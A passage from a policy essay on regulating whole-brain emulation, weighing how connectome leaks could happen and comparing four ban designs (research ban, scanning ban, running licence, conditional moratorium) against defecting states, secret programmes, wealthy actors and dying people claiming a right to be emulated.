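A finished connectome or a working emulation is most likely to leak, since the raw images are too bulky to steal easily. A thief with only the connectome could wait for researchers to publish a functional model.

After such a leak, governments could still forbid the scanning of other people and prevent large-scale use of the stolen file for some time. Running a thousand copies at full speed would need 10 million to 40 million H100s, about half to twice the 20.2 million AI chips Koopmanschap and Barten counted. No company could hide that many chips, and few would build a business on software they had to keep secret.

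One slow copy of a brain running in a private building would probably go unnoticed. Korzekwa observes that most technologies do harm roughly in proportion to how much people build, whereas a single AI system might be enough to cause a disaster. If some people broke a ban on emulation, it would still protect most workers, but it would not protect a stolen copy.

### Four designs for a ban

A government or group of governments could choose among these designs:

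- **A full research ban** would stop connectomics and functional modelling in animals as well as in people.
- **A ban on scanning human brains for emulation** would cap how much of one person's brain anyone may image at the scale of synapses.
- **A licence to run emulations** would leave scanning legal but require permission to run a human emulation, with data centres checking their customers.
- **A conditional moratorium** would forbid both scanning a whole human brain and running a human emulation until stated conditions were met.

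Governments could lift the moratorium once researchers can tell whether an emulated animal suffers, the law protects emulations from their owners, and inspectors can find an unlicensed copy.

| Design | State that openly defects | Secret state programme | Wealthy private actor | Claimed right to be emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full research ban | Must develop the methods alone | Has less civilian work to hide behind | Strong | Refuses it, and restricts science too |
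| Human scanning ban | Can start from published methods | Detectable while scans need thousands of microscopes | Strong while scans cost billions | Refuses it |
| Running licence | Almost no effect | Weak | Good in commercial data centres | Can grant it |
| Conditional moratorium | Can start from published methods | Similar to the scanning ban | Strong, but investors may wait for it to end | Delays it, if preservation stays legal |

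A state that openly defects is the hardest test for a ban. The full research ban would slow such a state most, because its scientists could not rely on new work from abroad. Under the other designs, laboratories elsewhere would keep publishing better staining methods and animal models, leaving the defector only the last steps. But a full ban would provoke the most opposition. At the United Nations, the attempt to include research in a cloning treaty ended without a treaty.

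Other governments could respond to a defector with sanctions or sabotage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a world in which states slow one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They think it could be stable only while states can see and damage their rivals' projects. Rivals could see and damage a hall with 16,000 microscopes but not a finished file, so the threat would lose most of its force once the scan was complete. If the defector were the United States or China, sabotage could also start a war. Scher and colleagues want those two countries to lead their proposed AI agreement together, but they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

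The full research ban would make a secret programme easier to recognise, an advantage its critics may overlook. Biopreparat could hide because real vaccine work went on in similar buildings. If nobody could legally map brains, inspectors who found racks of expanded brain tissue would know the work was illegal. The scanning ban would make violations somewhat harder to recognise because it protects neuroscience, but a log of every donated human brain would partly fix this. A running licence would do little to stop a secret government programme, since the government could hide its chips or exempt them.

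A wealthy private actor is easier to stop, because even a billionaire depends on suppliers, staff and a country to live in. Rules attached to research grants would not be enough, because some private actors may never need a government grant. These include the specialised start-ups and independent research organisations that Zanichelli and colleagues want to take on more of the work. Criminal law applies without a grant, and can reach people who move abroad. Heninger points out that American prosecutors tried Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, although he had moved himself and his business to the Bahamas. A licence would also help, because most private actors would have to rent chips from a company that would put its own business at risk by breaking the rules.

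The person claiming a right to be emulated would probably be dying and see emulation as their only chance of survival. A government with a permanent ban would have to refuse them, but one with a moratorium could offer preservation now and the possibility of a scan later, which is much easier to defend in court or on television. The offer may be worth little, because nobody can know whether today's methods preserve enough of a person until an emulation works. It would also leave a growing number of families with a relative in storage and a reason to want the moratorium lifted.

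A licence could satisfy the claim, but an official who refused to renew one would be switching off someone who might be a person. The law would need to guarantee that an emulation whose licence expired was at least stored rather than deleted. Korzekwa observes that regulators often take the blame for approvals that go badly but little blame for refusing useful things. This would encourage caution about granting the first licence, but less reliably about renewing it, when the emulation could plead for itself.

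The best combination on these tests is a conditional moratorium that caps the scanning of human brains, plus a licensing law for running emulations that takes effect if a scan leaks. It would spare nearly all present neuroscience and restrict the stage that inspectors can most easily see. Its main weakness is that mouse and fish research would continue, so each year a defecting state would have less work left to do.
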